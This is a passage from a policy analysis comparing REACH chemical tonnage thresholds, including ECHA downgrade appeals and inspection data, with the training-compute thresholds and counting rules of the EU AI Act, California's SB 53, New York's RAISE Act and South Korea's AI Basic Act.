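In an invented example, the Annex IX studies cost €500,000 and the company expects to sell the substance for ten years, so *K* is €50,000 a year. At a profit of €1,000 a tonne, crossing the 100-tonne threshold breaks even at 150 tonnes a year. A company that could sell 130 tonnes would give up about €30,000 a year by stopping just short of 100, but save €50,000. One that could sell 200 tonnes would give up about €100,000 to save the same amount, so it should pay for the studies. With these figures, no company has a reason to sell between 100 and 150 tonnes a year.

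The break-even point depends heavily on the profit per tonne. With the same studies, a speciality chemical that earns €10,000 a tonne breaks even at 105 tonnes, and a bulk chemical that earns €200 a tonne breaks even at 350. If another registrant already has the studies and sells access to them for €100,000, the break-even point in the first example falls from 150 tonnes to 110. The incentive to stay small is therefore strongest for the first company to approach a band, whose growth would have produced new evidence.

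A company that lies about its tonnage gives up no sales, but it risks discovery. Let *S* be the full price of the studies, *p* the chance that inspectors find out, and *F* the penalty, and assume that a company they catch has to do the studies as well. Lying then saves money on average when

$$S > p\,(S + F)$$

If the studies cost €500,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed €4.5 million to cancel the expected saving. Managers presumably consider more than this calculation when deciding whether to break the law, and they may fear prosecution or losing customers more than a fine. But ordinary fines do little to deter violations that are unlikely to be discovered.

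A company that updates late is taking a milder version of the same gamble. It keeps its €500,000 for another year, and may never have to spend the money if sales fall back below 100 tonnes before anyone notices.

### Substances that companies give up

Staying below the one-tonne threshold often means abandoning the substance, because 900 kilograms is rarely enough to sustain a business. Two surveys suggest that many companies have at least considered doing so.

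The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a consultants' study of the years 2010 to 2013, drew on 1,076 telephone interviews and 566 online responses. About 30% of the online respondents had experienced a substance being withdrawn. They usually responded by switching suppliers or changing a recipe, which suggests that many were customers of the company that withdrew the substance. Companies mostly dropped substances with low volumes and low value, those near the end of their commercial life, and those with an unattractive hazard profile. The inequality predicts the first group, because a low profit on a few tonnes can't cover the cost of a dossier.

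ECHA commissioned the other survey before the 2018 deadline, which covered older substances at 1 to 100 tonnes. It wanted to know which small and medium-sized companies might use its new online service for preparing dossiers. Camboni, Clark and Footitt (2017) collected 732 responses for *Segmentation of potential SME Market for ECHA Cloud Services for REACH Registration* and sorted companies by their attitude to registration. They estimated that about 15% were "No-Hopers", which had closed or would close once they understood what registration cost. Another group, the "Ignorers", either believed they had no duty to register or had decided to take the risk because enforcement was lax.

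Camboni and colleagues also report that, in the 2015 study, 27% of the companies interviewed by telephone and 22% of those that replied online had considered withdrawing a substance or not registering it. Around 15% in each group said that their products were no longer profitable.

Some companies that said they were considering a withdrawal may not have gone through with it, and companies that dislike a law have a reason to give pessimistic answers when a regulator asks about it. The 15% for No-Hopers was the consultants' best estimate in 2017, not a count of closures. These figures also cover only companies that give up a substance, or the business, entirely. A company that cut its output from 130 tonnes to 99 could truthfully say that it had withdrawn nothing, so the surveys' percentages don't show how often companies reduce output to get below a threshold.

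### The first BASF appeal

Tonnage downgrades have left a better record, because some of them ended in litigation. In a compliance check, ECHA examines the dossier and, if studies are missing, sends the company a draft decision within twelve months. The company has 30 days to comment, national authorities can propose changes, and ECHA then adopts a final decision. A company that downgrades in the meantime changes the list of studies it owes while ECHA is still settling that list. (An AI developer could not do this under a compute threshold, because it can't undo the training.)

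In 2019 ECHA ignored such downgrades. It judged each registration by the band that applied when the company received the draft, unless the company stopped making or importing the substance altogether.

Two BASF companies challenged this policy. They were the only registrants of a zinc phthalocyanine compound, and each had registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. On 27 June 2019 ECHA sent them a draft decision. On 9 July both moved to the 10 to 100 tonne band, and the next day ECHA found the updated dossiers complete. The companies explained that they had chosen the higher band because of an optimistic business forecast, that production had stayed "far below 1000 t/y", and that they planned to stop in 2020. Production could still have exceeded 100 tonnes, but ECHA did not investigate because this made no difference under its policy.

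In April 2020 ECHA adopted its decision based on the original tonnage band. It gave the companies until July 2022 to test in live rodents whether the substance damages DNA, to run long-term studies on fish and water fleas, and to identify what the substance breaks down into.

On 9 November 2021 the ECHA Board of Appeal annulled all four requests. ECHA had argued that REACH allowed it to consider only a complete stop, since Article 50 mentions no other reduction. The Board replied that Article 50 deals with stopping because a stop has special consequences for the registration, whereas a smaller downgrade leaves the registration in force with fewer duties. ECHA also admitted accepting downgrades that arrived after a check had begun but before the draft decision. The cut-off was therefore ECHA's administrative choice, not a legal requirement.

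The Board accepted that ECHA can set a cut-off to work efficiently, as long as it still considers "substantial new information" that arrives afterwards. ECHA considered the downgrades neither substantial, because they didn't supply any of the missing data, nor new, because the companies should have reported their lower volumes earlier. The Board disagreed on both points, because tonnage determines which studies a company must provide, and ECHA could not have known about the downgrades until the companies filed them.

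ECHA's most important argument was that the companies had owed the Annex IX data ever since they registered in that band. The Board held that a compliance check covers only what is missing from a dossier on the day ECHA adopts its decision, not earlier periods when the company was in breach. This is a weakness in the system, because a company can spend years in the higher band without the studies, downgrade when ECHA notices, and never supply them. National authorities might still penalise the earlier breach, but a fine wouldn't produce the missing data on, for example, whether the substance harms fish.

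The downgrades also meant that nobody had to provide the Annex IX studies. Because the two BASF companies were separate legal entities, they could have kept making almost 200 tonnes a year between them while staying in the lower band.

The Board made one exception, for a downgrade that amounts to an "abuse of procedure". A downgrade may be an abuse if it does not rest on "objective industrial or commercial considerations". ECHA can't presume abuse from the timing and has to examine each case, for instance by comparing the downgrade with the company's production volumes in earlier years.

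### ECHA's new rule and the second BASF appeal

The BASF ruling quickly affected another case. Arkema, a French chemical company, had moved its registration of heptan-1-ol from above 1,000 tonnes to the band below after receiving a draft decision, but ECHA still demanded Annex X studies. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2022), Arkema appealed within four weeks of the BASF ruling and relied on it. ECHA revoked the Annex X requests, and the case closed in January 2022.

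A client note from the law firm Steptoe, *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*, advised companies with a draft decision that they could assess whether to respond with a downgrade and should document the commercial reasons for it.

ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022) announced a new policy on 27 July 2022. A company's move to a lower tonnage band could now count until ECHA had sent the company its final decision, but the company had to prove how much it had made or imported in the preceding calendar year. After the final decision, the company's duty to produce safety evidence would stay the same even if it stopped manufacture or import completely.

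BASF had already faced this test with 1,6-dichlorohexane, which it registered in 2013 at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. ECHA sent a draft decision on 13 January 2022, and BASF did not comment. On 18 May, BASF downgraded its registration to 10 to 100 tonnes. When ECHA asked for evidence, BASF gave its 2021 volume, which was still in the higher band. It explained that a single customer had regularly bought more than 100 tonnes a year to make polymers, but had recently announced after negotiations that it would need less. ECHA looked at the 2021 figure, disregarded the downgrade, and ordered the Annex IX studies in November 2022.

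On 13 August 2024 the ECHA Board of Appeal annulled that part of the decision. The Board did reject BASF's argument that ECHA had settled the matter by accepting the updated dossier as complete, because a completeness check does not assess whether the contents are right. ECHA was entitled to investigate the downgrade, but it had looked only at one year's volume. It had not considered production in 2022 or the lost orders, and had not told the national authorities about BASF's explanation. The Board also placed the burden on ECHA to prove that the downgrade was an abuse.

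ECHA had a sensible reason for looking first at the preceding year's volume. It told the Board that many of the reasons companies give for a downgrade can count as commercial considerations. If the preceding year's volume was in the lower band, ECHA accepted the downgrade whatever the reason. The rule was quick and treated companies alike, but it could not account for a genuine fall in the current year. If BASF's sales dropped in 2022, the drop would not appear in the preceding year's volume until 2023, and by then ECHA had issued a final decision that no later change could affect.

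The Board's approach is fairer to such a company but much harder to administer. For each disputed downgrade, ECHA may have to read contracts, order books and several years of production records. The company holds these records, yet ECHA has to prove its case from them, whereas elsewhere in REACH the party with the information generally has to produce the evidence.

The Board asked for and received documents during the appeal, but it sent the case back to ECHA without establishing whether BASF's explanation was true or the downgrade was justified. The substance may still have been tested, because another registrant still owed the Annex IX studies. The dispute over 1,6-dichlorohexane was largely about who would share the cost, and ECHA had pointed out that a downgrade can affect the companies that stay in the higher band.

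Chemical Watch's *ECHA appeals board rules in BASF’s favour in 1,6-dichlorohexane tonnage case* (2024) reported that ECHA was still deciding how to react. It also quoted Eléonore Mullier, a lawyer at Steptoe, who welcomed the ruling and said companies often have many legitimate reasons to downgrade.

### Other appeals

Within a month of that ruling, ECHA conceded another BASF case, which concerned a testing proposal for 2,4,4-trimethylpentene. BASF had downgraded 20 days after the draft decision. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2024) records that ECHA removed BASF from the list of companies that had to provide an extended one-generation study, and that BASF then withdrew its appeal.

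LANXESS was in a similar position with 1,2-dichlorobenzene. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2024), the company received a draft decision in June 2023, told ECHA that its production had been falling continuously, and moved from above 1,000 tonnes to the band below. In October ECHA required an extended one-generation study because the company had still been above 1,000 tonnes in the preceding year. In December LANXESS filed another update that also lowered its band for 2022. If that update was accurate, ECHA had relied on an outdated figure that LANXESS had failed to correct.

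LANXESS appealed in January 2024, and the outcome is unclear. Seven months later, in the 1,6-dichlorohexane case, the Board rejected the same reliance on a single year's volume. That decision would have helped LANXESS considerably if its appeal was still pending.

| Company and substance | Change of band, in tonnes a year | Time from draft decision to downgrade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two BASF companies, zinc phthalocyanine compound | 100 to 1,000 → 10 to 100 | 12 days | Board annulled the Annex IX requests, 2021 |
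| Arkema, heptan-1-ol | Above 1,000 → 100 to 1,000 | Not published | ECHA revoked the Annex X requests, 2022 |
| BASF, 1,6-dichlorohexane | 100 to 1,000 → 10 to 100 | About 4 months | Board annulled the Annex IX requests to BASF, 2024 |
| BASF, 2,4,4-trimethylpentene | 100 to 1,000 → 10 to 100 | 20 days | ECHA removed BASF from the list, 2024 |
| LANXESS, 1,2-dichlorobenzene | Above 1,000 → 100 to 1,000 | 36 days | Unclear |

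### The animal-welfare argument

Two animal-protection groups, the PETA International Science Consortium and Cruelty Free Europe, joined the first BASF appeal on the companies' side. Article 25 of REACH allows testing on vertebrates only as a last resort. The groups argued that if the companies no longer had to provide Annex IX data, ECHA had no grounds to request tests under that annex. The Board agreed that ECHA's refusal to look at the downgrades might have led to unnecessary animal studies, and treated this as a separate breach.

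This is a good argument against ordering a study that no company is required to provide. It can't establish whether a company must provide the study, because that depends on whether the downgrade is genuine. It also applied to only part of that case, since neither the water flea study nor the work on breakdown products uses vertebrates. And when another registrant stays in the higher band, as with 1,6-dichlorohexane, a downgrade may spare no animals, because the laboratory still runs the same study and fewer companies pay for it.

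### What a downgrade proves

Three of the five companies or groups in the table downgraded within about five weeks of receiving a draft decision. The draft very likely played a part. But a company has 30 days to comment on a draft, and its staff look closely at the registration during that time, so they are most likely to notice an out-of-date band then.

A company may downgrade its tonnage band for several reasons. It may have registered in too high a band because it expected sales that never came, as the two BASF companies said they did. It may have lost a customer, or left an old figure in place for years because nothing depended on it. It may also have cut production to avoid the studies. Or the new figure may be false. A downgrade therefore does not prove a false declaration, and the Board did not find in any of these appeals that a company had lied about its volume.

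European chemical companies have also had many ordinary reasons to produce less. Cefic's *6th Progress Report for Improvement of REACH Registration Dossiers* (2025) covers a voluntary programme in which 196 companies review their own registrations. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of substances in the programme fell by 292, to 5,220. Cefic attributes this to plant closures, energy costs, changing demand and greater reliance on imports, but also to the work of meeting new regulatory requirements. Cefic has an interest in lighter rules, and a substance that leaves a voluntary programme has not necessarily left the market, but a plant closure is clearly an objective industrial reason to produce less.

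The Board's test is hardest to apply when a company cuts production because of the draft decision. Suppose a company makes 130 tonnes, learns from ECHA's draft decision that it must provide studies costing €500,000, and cuts its output to 99 tonnes. On the numbers used earlier, the cut makes commercial sense, and the draft decision was its main trigger. The Board treats commercial reasons and the arrival of the draft as alternative explanations, but here both apply.

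REACH expressly lets a company that receives a draft decision stop making the substance and owe nothing further unless it registers again. It would therefore be odd to call it an abuse when a company really does cut its volume to avoid further obligations, and exposure probably falls with the volume. It is more worrying if a company downgrades, waits for ECHA to finish the check and then returns to 130 tonnes. The company would owe the studies again, but ECHA would have to find out about the increase and start over.

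### What inspectors found

Appeals can't show how common any of this is, since they include only companies that ECHA refused and that chose to appeal. The best evidence on actual tonnages comes from inspections. ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) describes a campaign that national enforcement authorities ran between January and December 2019, after the last registration deadline for older substances. Inspectors checked 813 companies in 28 countries, mostly on site, and filled in a questionnaire for each of 1,420 substances. Of these, 1,193 needed a registration. The inspectors found at least one breach for 180 of them, or 15%, including 77 that the company had not registered.

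A breach rate of 15% does not mean that 15% of companies misstate their tonnage. Most of the breaches concerned missing registrations or substances that companies had registered as intermediates without controlling them strictly enough. For 576 substances with a full registration, however, inspectors compared the declared band with the real tonnage:

| Result of the comparison | Substances | Share |
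|---|---|---|
| Declared band was correct | 528 | 92% |
| Real tonnage was above the declared band | 17 | 3% |
| Real tonnage was below the declared band | 31 | 5% |

The 3% seems to be the only published figure for how often registrants are in too low a band. The 17 cases could include late updates and honest mistakes as well as false declarations, so the figure does not measure how often companies lie. The questionnaire also let inspectors note that some of the tonnage was exempt from registration. But an inspector who relies on a company's records may miss tonnes that the company has hidden well.

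The results also may not represent the European market, as ECHA warns. Each country chose which companies to inspect, and Germany and Belgium together supplied a third of the questionnaires. Even if inspectors had drawn the 576 substances at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%.

More registrants were in a band that was too high than in one that was too low. If companies mainly used the declaration to avoid studies, one would expect the opposite, although they might also have declared high bands without supplying the required studies. The finding also gives some support to the companies' account in the appeals, because about one registrant in twenty could have answered a draft decision with a truthful downgrade.

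The inspectors' findings on record-keeping suggest that neglect is a common cause of wrong bands. Only 376 of the 813 companies, or 46%, had a system to track their volumes against the band limits. Of those, 31% had software that warned them as they approached a limit. The others mostly tracked volumes by hand or reviewed them once a year. ECHA concluded that most of the companies could not have met the updating deadlines the Commission was about to introduce. Neglect is hard to separate from self-interest, because a company has little reason to buy software that shows when it owes more studies.

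Companies should have updated their registrations for 166 of the substances. They had failed to do so for 30, and the update was incomplete for another 11. These totals include changes of use as well as tonnage. A recent ECHA report still lists the lack of timely updates among the obstacles to managing chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

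The penalties were mostly mild. For the 180 substances in breach, authorities most often gave written advice, in nearly 80 cases. They imposed 17 fines and referred 36 cases to prosecutors or filed criminal complaints. These totals cover every kind of breach, so they don't show what happens to a company that deliberately understates its tonnage, but they suggest that a company in the wrong band could reasonably expect written advice rather than a fine of several million euros.

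A later inspection project found breaches in 7% of registrations for substances imported on their own and 32% of those for substances imported in mixtures, according to 3E, a regulatory information company. The figures cover compliance with registration duties in general, not tonnage bands specifically. But tonnage is harder to count in mixtures, and without exact concentrations, many importers may have miscounted or not realised that they had to count.

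### What exact volumes could reveal

If companies hold their volumes down to avoid studies, there should be unusually many companies just below 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern in tax data, where reported incomes often cluster below the point where a higher tax begins. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis for REACH.

The method is to fit a smooth curve to the number of companies at each volume, leaving out the area around the threshold, and use it to estimate how many would be there without the incentive. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

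| Yearly volume, in tonnes | Companies expected from the curve | Companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 95 | 40 | 40 |
| 95 to 100 | 38 | 68 |
| 100 to 105 | 36 | 16 |
| 105 to 110 | 34 | 24 |
| 110 to 115 | 32 | 32 |

There are 30 more companies than expected just below 100 tonnes and 30 fewer just above. A researcher would then repeat the comparison at 50 and 500 tonnes, where no new duty begins. A cluster there too would suggest that companies simply prefer round numbers.

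Clustering of declared volumes just below a threshold would show that the threshold affects the figures companies give, but not whether the companies had cut their output or lied about it. Comparing the declared volumes with customs records, raw material purchases or sales invoices would distinguish the two. If the volumes in those records also cluster below 100 tonnes, companies are making less, but if only the declared volumes do, many of the declarations are false.

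ECHA's database would not be enough for this analysis. Article 22 requires a company to update its quantity only if it moves into another band, so a registrant that grows from 60 tonnes to 99 doesn't have to report the change. The figure in its dossier may also be an old forecast. An analyst would need actual yearly volumes from companies or national authorities and would have to keep them confidential, though a chart of how many companies fall into each range would not reveal any company's sales.

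The same records could show how often draft decisions cause downgrades. According to Cefic, ECHA ran 251 compliance checks in 2024, covering 234 of the roughly 13,000 substances with full registrations. An analyst could therefore compare companies that received a draft decision with similar companies that did not. If both groups downgraded equally often, falling sales would explain most of the downgrades. If the first group downgraded far more often, the analyst would next check whether its volumes had really fallen, and whether they rose again after ECHA closed the file.

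## AI laws that use training compute: what is counted and what is owed

REACH has four tonnage thresholds and lists the studies required at each. AI laws based on training compute have one or two thresholds, and mostly they require the developer to evaluate its model but don't specify the tests.

The earliest AI law to use training compute was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025. The table compares the order with the laws in place in December 2026.

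| Law | Compute threshold | Who is covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Companies that put such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Applies since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | The same | Also notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The same; the Commission can enforce both levels since 2 August 2026 |
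| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers of such models, with heavier duties for those with large revenues | Public reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from the larger companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Companies responsible for such AI systems | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, reports to the science ministry | In force since January 2026, with fines postponed for at least a year |
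| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Companies developing such models | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Two steps in the European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The criterion has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

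Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the market) must document how it trained and tested the model and give information to businesses that build on it. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. At this level the provider must record its test results, but the Act does not require it to look for dangerous capabilities.

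That duty begins above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The provider must then also:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

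The open-source exemption does not apply at this level. (A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold.)

The Act has no third compute threshold, so a developer that uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP has the same list of duties as one that uses 2 × 10^25. Under REACH, a hundredfold increase from 5 tonnes to 500 adds two annexes of studies. The Commission does expect a provider's safety measures to be proportionate to the risks, so the developer of the larger model should do more, but how much more is a matter of judgment.

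The duties also last longer than a typical REACH study. The provider has to keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. The Commission considers that this life begins with pre-training, the main training run on a huge body of data, and continues for as long as the model is in use.

Under REACH, the importer is responsible for a foreign substance unless the manufacturer appoints a representative. The AI Act normally puts the duties on the model's developer, even if the developer is outside the EU and another firm builds the model into the app that Europeans buy. The other firm becomes responsible only if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU.

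In May 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. General enforcement still began on 2 August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

### One compute threshold in California, New York and South Korea

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). By the time it releases the model, the company must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger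 of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Most of the evidence comes from "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new model, they summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

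California defines reportable incidents more narrowly than the EU. If someone steals a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, California generally requires the developer to report the theft only if it leads to harm. The EU's AI Office considers a serious theft reportable in itself.

New York's legislature passed a different bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue limit as SB 53. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to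 the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer can't avoid it by having its offices elsewhere. It differs from SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in letting the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. As in California, penalties are at most $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

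South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the AI systems they train with the most compute, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. Its implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria for how advanced and risky the system is. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run.

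The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Agencies can sue a state, but only Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by two House members that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass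 much on AI before the November elections. No federal statute has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far.

### Evaluation without a list of tests

None of the AI laws specifies the required safety evidence as precisely as REACH does. Under REACH, a company that passes the 100-tonne threshold must provide a 90-day study in rats, and an OECD guideline sets out how to run it.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice. The code names four risks that providers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control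 over the model; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves the choice of tests largely to the provider. Companies that don't sign the code have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

California leaves developers even more freedom. In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 did not prescribe any particular standards for companies' safety plans, and the final law doesn't either. A large developer has to describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, but it chooses the tests and which results would be cause for concern. It could publish an undemanding framework, follow it and still comply with the law. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. In New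 York, a May 2026 bill (New York State Senate, 2026) would have a state office set minimum standards for these frameworks. It was still in committee when the Senate last updated the bill's page.

It makes sense not to write a list of AI tests into law, because an AI test becomes useless once every new model gets nearly full marks on it. A 90-day rat study from the 1990s, by contrast, is still informative. A duty to evaluate can also cover harms that nobody foresaw when the law passed, whereas Corvanol's liver tumours went unnoticed because the company had done everything on the list.

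Without a list of required tests, a regulator can't easily tell when evidence is missing. ECHA's staff can see that a dossier at 500 tonnes contains no 90-day study, but the AI Office has no such list to check against, so it has to judge whether the provider's whole approach was good enough. That judgement takes more expertise, and the provider can dispute it. Models are also hard to compare when their developers have tested them in different ways.

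REACH offers a possible compromise. Its annexes mostly name the property a company must investigate and leave the details of the method to separate guidelines, which the EU can update without changing the annexes. The European code of practice similarly names four risks, but there is no equivalent yet of the OECD guidelines for how to test for them.

### Counting the operations

Developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The legal definitions are broader, so a model can cross a threshold even if its published estimate is below it.

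Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens. The standard estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{12}) = 9.0 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they run in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed, and *U* is the average share of that speed they achieve. On 10,000 chips that each average 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the same training run takes about 26 days.

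This model's pre-training compute is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the developer also generates 1.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text with a model of the same size, keeps the best tenth for training, and discards the rest. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely.

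| Use of computation | Amount, in 10^24 FLOP | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating unpublished synthetic text | 0.6 | Counted, including the discarded text | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | 0.1 | Not counted | Not mentioned |

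The EU total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and the training of any older models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one. It excludes computation used for experiments that only taught the staff something, for generating publicly available synthetic data, and for evaluations. Excluding evaluations is sensible, because counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to do fewer safety tests.

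(For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission uses a simpler count, which includes only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters.)

SB 53 has one sentence on how to count training compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". New York's law uses the same wording. Neither law mentions synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer close to 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether to count them.

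Under REACH, an importer unsure how much solvent a mixture contains has to assume the highest possible amount. The EU guidelines let an AI provider use its best estimate of training compute, as long as it believes the figure is accurate to within 30%. If it honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to make the estimate before training ends. It expects them to track their actual compute use, which should catch many of the errors.

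### Models built on other models

When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the model's total. A different company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

For the model above, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP has no obligations as a provider, but one that adds 4 × 10^24 becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. A company that doesn't know how much computation went into the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

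The European Commission uses a fraction because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same amount of new data. A fixed limit would therefore cover minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the fraction as a high threshold that most modifications will not reach.

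SB 53 is harder to apply to modified models. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 seems to make B's version a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and B used only 3 × 10^25, so it is unclear whether either company has any duties for the modified model. Under the EU's rule, B would clearly be a provider because it added more than a third of the original compute.

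The counting rules also have gaps that are not limited to modified models. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation when it answers, but none of the thresholds counts this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code all fail to address it. Another gap involves distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs if they are unpublished, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A model's total can therefore understate the computation behind its abilities, but counting the stronger model's training would put many small models above the threshold merely because their developers had used a large one.

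### Who declares the figure

REACH and the AI laws both rely on the company to calculate its own number, but they differ in when the company does so and who receives the result.

| | REACH | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company first needs the figure | Before it makes or imports the first tonne | Before the main training run | When training begins |
| Who receives it | ECHA | The Commission, if the figure is above 10^25 FLOP | Nobody |
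| What happens if it rises | The company updates its registration, often after selling the larger volume | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold | The company takes on the duties of a frontier developer |
| Uncertain quantities | The company assumes the highest | The company gives its best estimate, to within 30% | No rule |

A provider in the EU has to estimate its training computation before pre-training starts, because it must reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much it will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the developer in the example had planned only the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, it would have had nothing to report. If it later decided on the extra training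 that would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks would start then.

The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before anyone can use it. But the provider does not need the Commission's approval to continue training after sending the notification.

California doesn't require such a notification. A developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26, and the report it publishes with a new model doesn't have to say how much compute was used. If it concludes that it is below the threshold and publishes nothing, the state has no routine way of noticing a mistake. The legislators seem to have been aware of this problem. They told the state's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

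### What a regulator can check

A regulator with access to a developer's records could check a compute figure fairly well. It could calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, then from the number of chips and how long they ran, and ask the developer about any difference. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company's invoices would provide a third source, as customs records do for the tonnage of imported chemicals.

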